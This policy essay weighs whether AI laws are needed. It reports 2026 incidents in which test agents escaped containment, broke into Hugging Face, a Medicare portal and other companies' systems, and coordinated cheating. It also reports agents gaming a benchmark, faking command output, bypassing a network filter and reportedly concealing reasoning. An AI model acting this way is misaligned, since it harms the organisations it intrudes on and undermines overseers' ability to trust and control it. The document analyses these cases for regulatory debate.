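In its March 2024 submission to the UN's advisory body, the OECD proposed a division of labour. It credited the UN with "undisputed expertise" in building countries' capacity, spreading the benefits of AI and protecting human rights. The OECD would supply expert analysis and a forum where governments share good practice and work with business. The UN was about to create new bodies in the field, so the OECD had a reason to stress what it already did. Its point about duplication was still fair, because the advisory body wanted a public review of AI policies every six months and the OECD was already surveying governments that often.

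The OECD offered to extend its policy database to UN members it did not yet cover, to let a UN official join its expert group on future risks, and to build a second version of the incident monitor with the UN. These offers would give poorer countries access to work they could not easily afford to repeat, but not necessarily any control over it. A government in the global South might reasonably hesitate to rely on an organisation that it had no part in setting up and whose members are mostly rich countries.

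The submission offered much less on the UN body's most ambitious ideas. On an international emergency response, including off-switches, the OECD could point only to experts who were studying the subject and might later make recommendations. On enforcement, it cited the contact points and the incident monitor.

The UN and the OECD complement each other best in incident reporting. The UN's directory of cyber contacts reaches governments that the OECD cannot, and the OECD has a form for describing what an AI system did. If an AI agent broke into a ministry in Nairobi, officials there could use the form to record the attack in the same terms as officials in Canberra, and use the directory to send them the record.

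## Is the evidence of danger strong enough to legislate on?

People who call for AI laws often make three claims together: that current AI systems already do harm nobody authorised, that more capable systems could cause a catastrophe such as a pandemic, and that AI could realistically kill everyone. Incident records can establish what current systems do. The claim about catastrophe also depends on what future models will be able to do and how well people will control them, and tests of today's models provide only limited evidence about either. The claim about extinction is supported by arguments and expert opinions, but there are no past cases.

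A legislator doesn't have to accept all three. If AI agents break into computers, a duty to report break-ins makes sense whatever one believes about extinction. A ban on training more capable models would need much more evidence.

### The break-ins of 2026

The largest known incident began while OpenAI was testing how well its models could carry out cyberattacks. The company had reduced the usual safeguards and meant to keep the models off the internet. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models reached the internet anyway, searched other companies' systems for answers to the test, and broke into Hugging Face over the weekend of 11 July. They ran code on dozens of its servers and obtained a limited amount of private data.

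Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and announced it on 16 July, before it knew whose agents were responsible. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the intruder reached some internal datasets and several credentials, but that the company found no tampering with the public models users download. OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents on 20 July and said so publicly the next day.

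Two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, then examined how the agents had behaved. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is by three people who spent a total of six days at OpenAI. One of them, Greenblatt (2026), reports in a summary of the same name that about 1,200 agents in separate test environments used an unauthorised message board to help one another cheat, and about 700 joined the attack. OpenAI did not pay the investigators, but their agreement with the company covered only 7–13 July and left out the extent of the compromise and the quality of OpenAI's safeguards. Outsiders have therefore confirmed much of what the agents did, but the public still depends on the two companies for an account of the damage.

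OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), which Anthropic published on 30 July, reported that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations, with the earliest break-in in April. In the most serious case, they reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. In another, a model published a malicious software package, and 15 systems ran it in the hour or so it was online. The two organisations Anthropic had managed to contact had not noticed anything. Anthropic said it was discussing an outside review with METR.

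The three incidents involved six runs, or about one in every 23,500 that Anthropic searched. That rate is a poor guide to how often agents misbehave elsewhere. It may be too low even for Anthropic, which later reported a fourth incident, according to ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026).

Meta confirmed on 5 August that one of its models had hacked another company during a test. Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) attributes the incident to a configuration error that gave the model internet access. Mann's *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* cites an unnamed source who said the model had also changed the other company's internal systems.

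Google's Gemini model entered the systems of three companies in May, but Google confirmed this only on 18 September, after the Wall Street Journal reported it. Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm* reports that the model guessed a password to enter one company's systems and used credentials it had found online for the other two. Google said that the model had stopped itself each time and that the company did not need to tell the public, because its safety checks had worked. Public information about the Meta and Google cases comes from the companies and from journalists' sources.

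The Australian breach took place outside these hacking tests. On 19 June, local time, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending entered a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, the public health insurance programme. The agent saw unpublished aggregate statistics and the names of internal files, according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had opened patients' records.

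Documents tabled in Australia's parliament show what followed in unusual detail. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses them to show that OpenAI had recorded the incident internally by 12 August but did not email the agency that runs Medicare until 10 September, 83 days after the breach. The agency's staff missed the email at first, then confirmed on 15 September that the portal was vulnerable. The prime minister's office heard about the breach nine days after the email arrived.

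The Medicare breach did little damage compared with the 2022 breach at the Australian insurer Medibank, where criminals compromised the data of about 9.7 million people, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). The Medicare case is alarming because nobody had told the agent to break in and the government did not notice that it had.

These cases are strong evidence that current agents sometimes do unauthorised harm, but much weaker evidence of how often they do it. METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against users' intentions, broke out of tests or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Nobody has published how many tasks agents completed without trouble over the same period, so we can't calculate a rate.

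### Whether the incidents were engineering mistakes

Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for computer science with Yann LeCun, were among 400 scientists from 34 countries who signed an open letter proposing a body to set containment standards for the whole industry and publish serious incidents. According to the Hungarian news site Infostart, LeCun did not sign because he thinks the incidents mainly reflect engineering mistakes and are not signs of an existential risk from AI.

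Much of the record supports him. Anthropic's instructions told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it connected, so Claude treated real companies as part of the exercise. Anthropic considers this closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. The same outside firm, Irregular, ran the tests that went wrong with Anthropic's, Meta's and Google's models, so better checks at one contractor might have prevented all of these incidents.

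Ordinary mistakes also contributed to the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI missed or failed to act on several warning signs in the preceding weeks, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). One OpenAI team had noticed agents using a message board and reaching the internet in late May, but the people who handled a related fault in early July did not understand what that meant. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

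LeCun's explanation fits the agents' own choices less well. One OpenAI agent wrote in its reasoning that attacking Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized", but the attack went ahead. OpenAI found that cheating had become more common during one of the model's training runs, and that the training had then reinforced it. The company concluded that alignment had failed as much as security had, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May*.

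Opus 4.7, the oldest Anthropic model in the three incidents, recognised in all four of its runs that it had reached a real company and continued anyway. The newest model stopped once it realised this. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic about the difference, but says that three unplanned incidents are not a controlled comparison. Better containment would have protected the victims in every case, but it would not have changed how Opus 4.7 behaved once outside.

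Engineering mistakes are an ordinary reason to regulate, even when the machine has no bad intentions. Governments inspect boilers because people build them badly. In an August letter about Meta's breach, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) called such misconfigurations "unacceptable when the stakes are this high" and asked for federal rules on testing, containment and disclosure. If LeCun is right, the incidents do little to justify limits on how capable a model may be, but they still support these narrower rules.

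An opponent of new law could reply that the companies are already fixing the problem. Irregular says it has resolved every issue it knew about, and OpenAI has built more isolated test environments, so a statute might only add paperwork. This argument would be more persuasive if outsiders could check the repairs and if Google had disclosed its own case before journalists found out. In the EU, the debate is partly about enforcing existing law, since Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, considers the AI Act suitable for dealing with such risks.

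### From break-ins to catastrophe

A blackout or a pandemic would be a far greater harm than a stolen dataset. To cause harm on that scale, a model would need abilities that current models may lack, and the people responsible for it would have to fail to control it or choose to misuse it.

The evidence is strongest for cyberattacks. OpenAI says that without sufficient safeguards its models can now find and exploit weaknesses across several computer systems, and it expects many other models, including open ones, to catch up soon. In May, Google reported what may be the first known case of criminals using AI to discover and exploit a previously unknown software flaw, according to Axios' *AI-assisted hacking is already here, Google warns* (2026). The Straits Times reported that Anthropic has suggested small models may be only months from copying themselves between devices like a computer worm,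 and such a worm would have no central off switch.

Demis Hassabis called the year's incidents early warning shots and thinks they could become major over the next couple of years without more work on security. Developers know their systems best but also have products to sell, so a legislator should want outside confirmation.

Test scores are less useful as evidence of danger than they seem. ExploitGym, the test OpenAI was running in July, contains 898 tasks in which a model must break into a piece of software. Before the incident, OpenAI's models had together produced correct answers to 700 of them. But in July, agents found a general way to cheat in only four hours, and OpenAI's version of the test did not check whether they had reached an answer by the intended route. A high score could therefore reflect skill at breaking into the software or skill at cheating, which would worry a regulator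 for different reasons.

The best experiment on biology, however, a randomised trial with 153 novices, found that those who had help from AI models did not do significantly better on the main outcome than those who did not. This counts against confident claims that chatbots already let an untrained person carry out difficult laboratory work. It doesn't show that AI makes no difference, because a trial of this size can miss a large effect. If the novices were split into two equal groups and one in 20 succeeded without AI, the trial would reliably detect an improvement only if AI raised that to about one in five. The trial also used models from mid-2025, which newer ones have since surpassed. The UN's scientific panel likewise could not determine how far AI raises the risk of a deliberate pandemic.

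Models that deceive their testers would undermine all such evidence. In November, Business Standard relayed claims by unnamed sources that some advanced internal models had concealed their reasoning or given misleading explanations. Outside researchers at METR and Redwood have verified milder behaviour. They found that agents had faked the output of a command in more than 7 per cent of the transcripts they studied, but the agents were trying out the technique in ways that were easy to notice. The deception was mostly aimed at an automated scorer and seldom seemed aimed at people.

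Together, this evidence makes a cyber catastrophe plausible enough to plan for. The evidence that AI could lead to a biological catastrophe is much less settled, and better trials could resolve some of the uncertainty.

### Why a probability of extinction is a judgement

Nobody can check a probability of extinction against past outcomes, the way an insurer can check its estimate of house fires against the houses that burn down. Evan Hubinger puts the probability at more than 10 per cent within the next decade. Spread evenly over ten years, 10 per cent is about 1 per cent a year. Someone else might put the chance over the decade at 0.1 per cent, or about 0.01 per cent a year. Both would expect the world to survive the next year, so its survival would be very weak evidence for either view. A person who started by giving each view a 50 per cent chance of being right should afterwards give Hubinger's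 49.7 per cent.

Such a number reflects how persuasive someone finds a chain of arguments that developers will build AI far more capable than people, that it will have harmful aims, and that nobody will be able to stop it. People can examine the same evidence and reach different estimates. One of the investigators of the Hugging Face attack wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that it was "a major warning shot" and might be the last, but stressed that this was a personal view. LeCun saw engineering mistakes in the same summer's events.

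The estimates have some value, since the people giving them know a great deal about how models behave. But there is no record of past cases to check them against, so a statute should not depend on whether the figure is 2 or 20 per cent. The same caution applies to claims that the danger is negligible, which can't be checked against past cases either.

### Acting before the evidence is complete

*How can policymakers manage AI risks under uncertainty?* (Régis, Tiedrich and Bérubé, 2026) appears on the OECD's AI site but gives its authors' own views. It distinguishes risk, where governments can estimate how likely a harm is and how bad it would be, from uncertainty, where they cannot reliably estimate one or both. For example, we may know that AI can help with certain cyberattacks without knowing how many more attacks an economy will suffer.

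According to the article, the International AI Safety Report, a research review led by Bengio, documents important gaps of this kind across a range of AI risks. Régis and her colleagues call the result an evidence dilemma. Governments that act early may impose rules that prove useless, but if they wait for conclusive data, it may come too late to prevent the harm.

Whether to legislate depends partly on how long the damage from an AI failure would last. Suppose a government is considering a law that would require stricter tests and containment for one year. The law would cost society $2 billion in delay and compliance, and would halve the chance of a serious AI failure that year. A failure would do $10 billion of damage a year for as long as its effects lasted. The total loss would be $10 billion if everything could be repaired within a year, but $500 billion if the damage were permanent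 and we counted 50 years of it.

The law's expected benefit is half the chance of a failure multiplied by the loss. The government should legislate when that is more than $2 billion.

| Chance of a failure without the law | Expected benefit if the damage is repairable | Expected benefit if the damage is permanent | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $5 million | $250 million | Wait in both cases |
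| 1% | $50 million | $2.5 billion | Legislate only if permanent |
| 10% | $500 million | $25 billion | Legislate only if permanent |
| 50% | $2.5 billion | $125 billion | Legislate in both cases |

The law is worth its cost only if the chance of a failure is above 40 per cent when the damage would be repairable, or above 0.8 per cent when it would be permanent. Two legislators who agree that the chance is 10 per cent can therefore vote in opposite ways if one expects repairable damage and the other expects permanent damage.

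The law may also be hard to reverse. If the danger lasted only one year but the law stayed in force for ten, its cost would rise to $20 billion. Even if the damage it prevented would be permanent, the law would then be justified only if the chance of that damage were above 8 per cent. This is a good reason to give early rules an expiry date.

How much the law would help is the weakest number in the example, and the one people argue about least. If the law cut the chance of a failure by one hundredth instead of half, a legislator would again need a 40 per cent chance of permanent damage to justify it. This matters most in arguments about extinction. The loss is so large that even a tiny probability of it seems to justify any law, provided the law makes extinction less likely. Someone who proposes a costly rule on those grounds should have to explain how it would do that.

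Régis and her colleagues favour an approach that relies less on such estimates. They recommend a short guide by three researchers, supported by the Montreal AI institute Mila, which calls on governments to reduce society's vulnerabilities, limit how far harm can spread and stay able to adapt. Australia could, for instance, repair its portals, detect intruders sooner and give developers an emergency contact that is monitored at night. These measures would be worth having even if no AI agent ever attacked again, because human criminals will continue to attack. They would do little about a developer that trains a model it cannot control, so they can supplement rules for developers but not fully replace them.

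### Findings that would change minds

LeCun's reading can be tested. If the break-ins stop once developers and contractors have secured their test environments, even as models become more capable, he is largely right and containment standards may be enough. If agents keep breaking out of environments that independent inspectors have approved, or do so while working for ordinary customers with every safeguard switched on, it would be hard to keep blaming the setup.

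A larger biology trial with 2026 models should make supporters of safety-first regulation less worried if it again found no meaningful benefit to novices, but a clear benefit should worry anyone who now relies on the earlier result. Repeated, controlled tests could show whether newer models stop when they realise that a target is real. Anthropic has one example of this, and Google says Gemini stopped itself too. If models did so consistently in thousands of trials with no sign that anyone was watching, that would be some of the best evidence yet that control of models is keeping up with their capabilities.

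METR wants independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst incidents, with permission to run the models and study their training data. Such an investigation could find that a developer had rewarded its agents for cheating and that changing the training stopped it, which would strengthen the case for leaving developers to fix such problems. Evidence that the behaviour came back after every attempt to remove it would support legislation instead.

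A year without reported incidents would be the hardest finding to interpret. Google's case took about four months to become public, and Anthropic found its own only because it went looking. Unless developers have to search their records and report what they find, such a year could mean either that agents had become safer or that nobody had checked.

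## Can voluntary commitments do the work of law?

Frontier developers have done most of their safety work without being legally required to. In 2026 OpenAI paused some of its training and shelved a model it had planned to release, and Anthropic searched its own records for break-ins that nobody else had noticed. But each company decides what its promises mean, whether it has kept them and when to change them. The EU and several American states now have binding rules on frontier models, though regulators have barely begun to use them.

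### The Seoul promises

The companies that signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit in May 2024 promised to assess a model's risks before releasing it and, "as appropriate", during training. Each would set thresholds at which a risk became intolerable, decide in advance what to do on reaching one, and publish both in a safety framework. A company would not develop or release a model if it could not keep the risks below its thresholds. This resembles the safety-first approach, but each company sets its own thresholds and judges its own evidence.

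Publishing a framework was the easiest promise to keep, and anyone could check whether a company had done so. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reports that eight of the twenty companies that had signed by 2025, including all three Chinese signatories, had not published one. Earlier, at the Bletchley summit in 2023, four developers had agreed to let governments test their models before release. Three of them had yet to give Britain's institute that access by late April 2024, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*.

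It is hard to hold companies to the frameworks they did publish. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored 12 of them on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores were low, which the researchers think may be natural in such a young field. They were more concerned that many commitments were too vague for readers to predict what a company would do or to check later whether it had kept them. For instance, a company can hardly break a promise of "appropriate" safeguards if it also decides what is appropriate.

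*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) recommends that outsiders check whether companies follow their frameworks, because this is often unclear. By May 2025, only Anthropic and G42, a company from the United Arab Emirates, stood out for committing to commission such reviews. A year earlier, Yoshua Bengio had welcomed the Seoul promises but said they would "obviously have to be accompanied by other regulatory measures", according to Tech Monitor's *AI safety commitments*.

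### A dropped pledge and some real pauses

Anthropic once pledged in its safety policy to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. It dropped the pledge in a new version of the policy that took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

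A sensible argument for the change is that if a careful developer stops while a careless one continues, the public may end up with the careless one's model and be no safer. But a company is least likely to have a significant lead when the race is close, which is also when it is most tempted to cut corners, so the revised policy gives people the least protection when they need it most. The revision also supports the view of OpenAI's Leo Gao that no company will stop alone, which is an argument for a rule that applies to all of them.

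Both leading companies paused some work later that year. According to Axios, OpenAI said in August that it had suspended for two weeks the reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding good results) that prepares its latest models for release. It also kept its largest planned training run of this kind on hold until 28 August. Anthropic stopped outside tests of its models' hacking ability and paused the training environments it considered riskier for several weeks.

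OpenAI went further after 20 September, when an agent in a training run bypassed a network filter and queried an outside chatbot. The company stopped that run and said it would pause all other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. The Wall Street Journal then reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests, according to Reuters.

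OpenAI gave up revenue and time by pausing, and a licensing office might well have reached the same decision about the model. The pauses are good evidence that companies sometimes act on bad test results without a law, but weaker evidence that they will stop for long enough, because OpenAI chose which models to pause and made its own confidence in its new safeguards the test for restarting. Its decision also did nothing to stop a rival from training a model with the same fault.

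### How long companies took to disclose incidents

OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack a day after tracing it, whereas Google took about four months to confirm what Gemini had done. OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to investigate, and nine days later Anthropic disclosed its three break-ins, the earliest of which had happened about three months before.

Notifying the victim took longest in the Medicare case. After recording the breach internally, OpenAI took at least 29 days to email the Australian agency, although it needed no further investigation to know whose computers its agent had entered.

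OpenAI and Anthropic each told the European Commission about their July disclosures before making them public, according to Financial Express' *Europe’s stricter AI rules to kick in from August 2*. Within days, a regulator would have new powers to fine the companies, so we can't tell whether they would have done this without the law.

### The White House Accord

Donald Trump and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. The executives came from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control for companies that train and release frontier models:

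- The company monitors what its models can do and whether they follow its intentions, during training and after release. It covers cyber, biological and chemical risks, and makes sure that models do not hack into other systems.
- An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that someone fixes the problems it finds.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls.
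- An independent committee of the company's board receives the reports and makes sure that the problems are fixed.

The accord responds directly to the summer's break-ins and covers training as well as release, a point on which some national laws are weaker. But it contains no penalty, and Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it does not establish a common auditor or specify a single way of testing. Two companies could therefore both claim to comply even if their auditors apply very different standards. The auditor reports to the client's board, so outsiders may never learn that a company failed.

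Trump called the accord "morally binding", but that has no legal effect. Several executives, including Microsoft's Satya Nadella, attended the meeting without signing, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. The signatories accepted that it might make sense to turn the measures into law later.

On 3 December officials and the companies agreed that by 31 December each company would form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce how it will put its controls in place. Minimum standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and by then each company "will aim to" have a board committee review its compliance, according to Channel NewsAsia's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. These dates make the accord easier to check than the Seoul promises were, because by February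 anyone can ask a company for its auditor's name. It will be much harder to establish whether the auditor found anything and whether the company acted on it.

The government's other voluntary scheme, the early testing in Trump's June order, is even harder to judge. A draft would have had developers give 90 days of access before release, but the signed order sets this at about a month, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). In September a group of organisations asked Trump to publish the framework for these reviews, in ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026). While the framework is secret, the public may have no reason to feel safer even if a developer keeps every promise under it.

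### What companies can do faster than legislators

A company can stop a training run in an afternoon. The EU needed more than two years after the political agreement on the AI Act before it could fine a frontier developer, and New York's law does not take effect until January 2027. A legislature that began work the day after the Hugging Face attack would probably still be holding hearings, while the accord's signatories agreed on deadlines for auditors within about nine weeks.

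Companies also know more about their systems than officials do. Their engineers can read an agent's full reasoning and rerun a test with one setting changed, while an official has to ask for the records and then find someone who understands them. Legislators have borrowed heavily from the safety frameworks that companies first wrote for themselves, and Stelling and colleagues observe that new laws increasingly build these frameworks into reporting requirements. Without the early frameworks, California legislators would have had little idea what to require.

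Punishment can also lead companies to hide incidents. Anthropic searched its test records without being told to, but a company that expected a fine for every break-in it found might search less carefully. Legislators can reduce this problem by punishing concealment more heavily than the incident itself. That would also help honest companies, which now get bad publicity for what they disclose while quieter rivals avoid it.

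These arguments are good reasons for companies to act before a law exists and for legislators to consult those companies, but not for keeping a promise voluntary once everyone knows what it should contain. A developer that already plans to hire an auditor loses little if the law requires one, and gains if the law also applies to competitors that would rather not hire one.

### What the EU requires of frontier developers

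The EU's AI Act places its heaviest duties for general-purpose models on those with "systemic risk", meaning a danger that comes with the most advanced capabilities and could spread across the EU. This class includes models trained with more than 10^25 operations, although a developer can argue that its model should be excluded. The Commission can add a model below that threshold after an alert from its panel of independent scientists, and a simple majority of the panel is enough to issue one, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*.

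The developer must evaluate the model, including by having testers attack it to find weaknesses. It must also assess and reduce systemic risks, including those that arise from developing the model, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its hardware from intruders. These duties began in August 2025, but for models already on the market by then, developers have until August 2027 to comply. The duties still apply if a developer publishes a model's weights.

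Much of the detail of companies' duties under the EU's AI Act is in a code of practice, which independent experts drafted and the EU published in July 2025. Following the code gives a company a recognised way to show that it obeys the law, and a company that refuses must show this by other means. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the code. The journalist Joana Soares (2026) reported in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* that Elon Musk's company signed only the chapter on safety and security and Meta signed nothing. Meta must still meet the Act's duties, whereas a company that did not join the Seoul commitments or the White House Accord has no duties under them.

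Signatories set out in their own frameworks how much risk they will accept, much as they promised in Seoul, but they must give the framework to the EU's AI Office. They must also first report a serious incident within two to 15 days, depending on the harm, and normally have to use independent outside evaluators. The Act requires an evaluation, but the firmer rule about using outsiders is in the code, so Meta could argue that thorough internal tests are enough. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, has described outside testing as an obligation of the Act itself, which somewhat overstates the requirement.

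The Commission has been able to enforce all this since 2 August 2026. It usually begins by asking for information, and it may interview a company's staff, according to AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026). If the answers are inadequate, it can test the model itself or appoint independent experts to test it. A regulation that took effect on 10 August sets out how developers must give access for these tests, as Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* explains. The Commission can then demand better safeguards or restrict the model's sale in the EU, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026).

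The maximum fine is 3 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer with a turnover of €20 billion could therefore be fined up to €600 million. A developer with a turnover of €200 million could be fined up to €15 million, which is 7.5 per cent of its turnover. The maximum is €15 million for any company with a turnover below €500 million, so it is a larger share of turnover for smaller companies. The Commission must find that a company broke the rules intentionally or negligently before fining it, and can set the fine below the maximum.

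### What the Commission has done with its powers

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Virkkunen told the Polish broadcaster TVN24, in *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją. "Istnieje ryzyko*, that about ten companies with the most advanced models received questions on safety and about 20 received questions on copyright. The recipients included Chinese companies. The safety questions covered containment during tests, outside evaluation and how developers monitor a model once customers use it.

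OpenAI and Anthropic had already volunteered documents about the summer's break-ins, but the AI Office found them insufficient and made formal requests, according to a Euronews report cited in Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026). On 6 November it asked both companies further questions about how many incidents there had been, which had affected Europe, and how the companies had changed their precautions. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor (Uuk, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, 2026). KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages* (2026) reported that the Commission had their replies by 24 November.

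By early December the Commission had neither fined a frontier developer under these rules nor announced a formal case against one. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cited unnamed sources who expected the Commission to open proceedings against both companies in December or January. The Commission's spokesperson confirmed only that it had asked for information and was assessing the replies.

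Virkkunen maintains that the Act gives Europe enough tools, and the Commission's spokesman Thomas Regnier calls the rules "fully fit for purpose", according to *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* in The New Indian Express. The requests let the AI Office insist on more when the voluntary documents fell short, which nobody could have done under the Seoul commitments.

But Virkkunen also told reporters in Lisbon that the Commission had learned of some incidents from the press. The companies had filed reports, she said, but the Commission still lacked an overall picture, partly because developers do not always know what their agents are doing. Developers cannot report what they do not know, so a duty to report needs to come with a duty to keep logs and search them.

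The summer's incidents are a poor test of whether the threat of fines deters anyone, since most of them happened before the Commission could impose one. OpenAI's incident of 20 September came afterwards, so the threat does not prevent every failure, but one contained incident is little evidence of how many others the threat prevented. Enforcement began four months ago, and Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a French nonprofit, told Soares that its first three to six months were likely to set the tone for years.

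The Commission may also hesitate for political reasons. When it announced an €890 million fine against Google under a different law in July, Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened consequences. The first fine under the AI Act would almost certainly fall on an American company too.

The AI Office is also small for the job. It has around 125 staff, according to The New Indian Express, and lawmakers want more. Pisonero Hernández reported an earlier count in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*, with 40 of the 140 working on safety. If those 40 were spread evenly, there would be about four for each of the ten or so companies that received safety questions. That is enough to read documents and ask good questions, but probably not to test every new frontier model in depth.

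### The American state laws

California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois has also passed a frontier safety law, SB 315. The table compares the California and New York laws with the EU's rules and the White House Accord.

| Rule | Who it covers | Main duties | Outside check | Maximum penalty | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
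| EU AI Act | Developers of models with systemic risk, presumed above 10^25 operations | Evaluate the model, reduce risks, report serious incidents and protect the model | Commission can test the model; code of practice normally requires outside evaluators | Higher of 3% of worldwide turnover and €15 million | Duties August 2025; enforcement August 2026 |
| California SB 53 | Developers of models above 10^26 operations, with more duties above $500 million in revenue | Publish a safety framework and follow it; report incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | No audit required | $1 million per violation | January 2026 |
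| New York RAISE Act | Developers above the same computing and revenue lines | Publish a safety framework and follow it; report incidents within 72 hours | No audit required | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | January 2027 |
| White House Accord | Six companies that signed | Monitor models, check the controls and fix problems | Auditor that reports to the company's board | None | Signed September 2026; first deadline 31 December |

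Under SB 53, a large developer can face a penalty for breaking its own framework or for making a materially misleading statement about catastrophic risk. But it may change the framework at any time if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. So California law would not have stopped Anthropic from dropping a pledge to pause, though it could have required the company to explain the change.

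The penalties are small for companies of this size. A developer with $20 billion in annual revenue earns $1 million in about 26 minutes. A determined attorney general could allege many violations, and the publicity might hurt more than the money. But the EU's €600 million penalty would be far harder to treat as a cost of doing business.

SB 53's reporting duty is also narrow, despite its short deadlines. A loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model's deception of its developer to get around controls can also count, but only if it shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The Medicare breach injured nobody, so it would probably not have qualified. Even if it had, the statute would have required OpenAI to tell California's emergency services office but not the Australian agency.

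Suppose the developer of Heron, the hypothetical coding agent that broke into other machines in three of 1,000 test jobs, decides this rate is acceptable and releases it. Under the White House Accord, an auditor could object, but the board committee could side with the developer and nothing further would happen. In California, the attorney general could act if the developer's framework set a limit of one intrusion per 1,000 jobs, but not if it allowed five. In the EU, the Commission could test Heron, conclude the developer's limit was too lax and order changes. Heron could go on sale first under all three, because none requires approval before release.

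California legislators have also tried to regulate the auditors. In its original 2025 version, AB 1405 would have required AI auditors to enrol with the state before doing certain audits, and given the public a way to report their misconduct. Under SB 813, the attorney general would have approved private bodies to certify AI models, and a certified developer would have gained a defence against some lawsuits over injury or damage. The governor has since signed legislation on independent auditors, with OpenAI's support.

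Enrolment makes a bad auditor easier to identify and exclude. A legal defence gives developers a reason to seek certification, but also a reason to seek the most lenient certifier, and it leaves victims worse off if that certifier was wrong. It would be safer to give the defence only to developers who did not choose their own certifier.

### Gaps that the laws leave open

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, before any customer was involved. The EU's powers are most disputed at this stage. The AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. Four members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, who led its negotiations on the law, say this leaves Europeans "unprotected". The Commission replies that it can enforce the law from the testing phase onwards if a loss of control affects the EU's internal market.

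The text supports both readings. The exemption is broad, but developers of models with systemic risk must also assess the dangers that come from developing them, and Bloomberg's sources suggest that the Commission may treat the break-ins as a failure to do so. The exemption also excludes tests in real-world conditions, though that exclusion fits these cases poorly because it was written for planned product trials and these agents were supposed to stay in a sealed environment. The Commission's argument should be easiest where a company was testing a model it had already put on sale. A court may have to decide the other cases, and until then a developer can reasonably claim not to know what the law requires.

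California law requires large developers to regularly send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. Officials can read what a developer concluded, but they cannot test the model to check whether the conclusion is right.

Even regulators with the power to demand access to a model can struggle to get it. Virkkunen said before August that access would become mandatory once the Commission's powers took effect. Yet it took months for the EU to test Anthropic's Mythos model following US export control orders, and an EU official admitted that this could happen again. The American government can still block access that European law requires Anthropic to give. Outside evaluators with no legal powers are in a weaker position, because they depend on the developer for access and may not be invited back after a critical report.

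Auditors have a similar problem because the developers they audit pay them. If a developer pays $2 million a year and can choose another firm next year, the auditor risks losing that income by being strict. Most auditors will still be honest, but strict ones will tend to lose clients to more lenient ones. The White House Accord does not address this, and the EU's code lets a company choose its own evaluators as long as they are independent and qualified.

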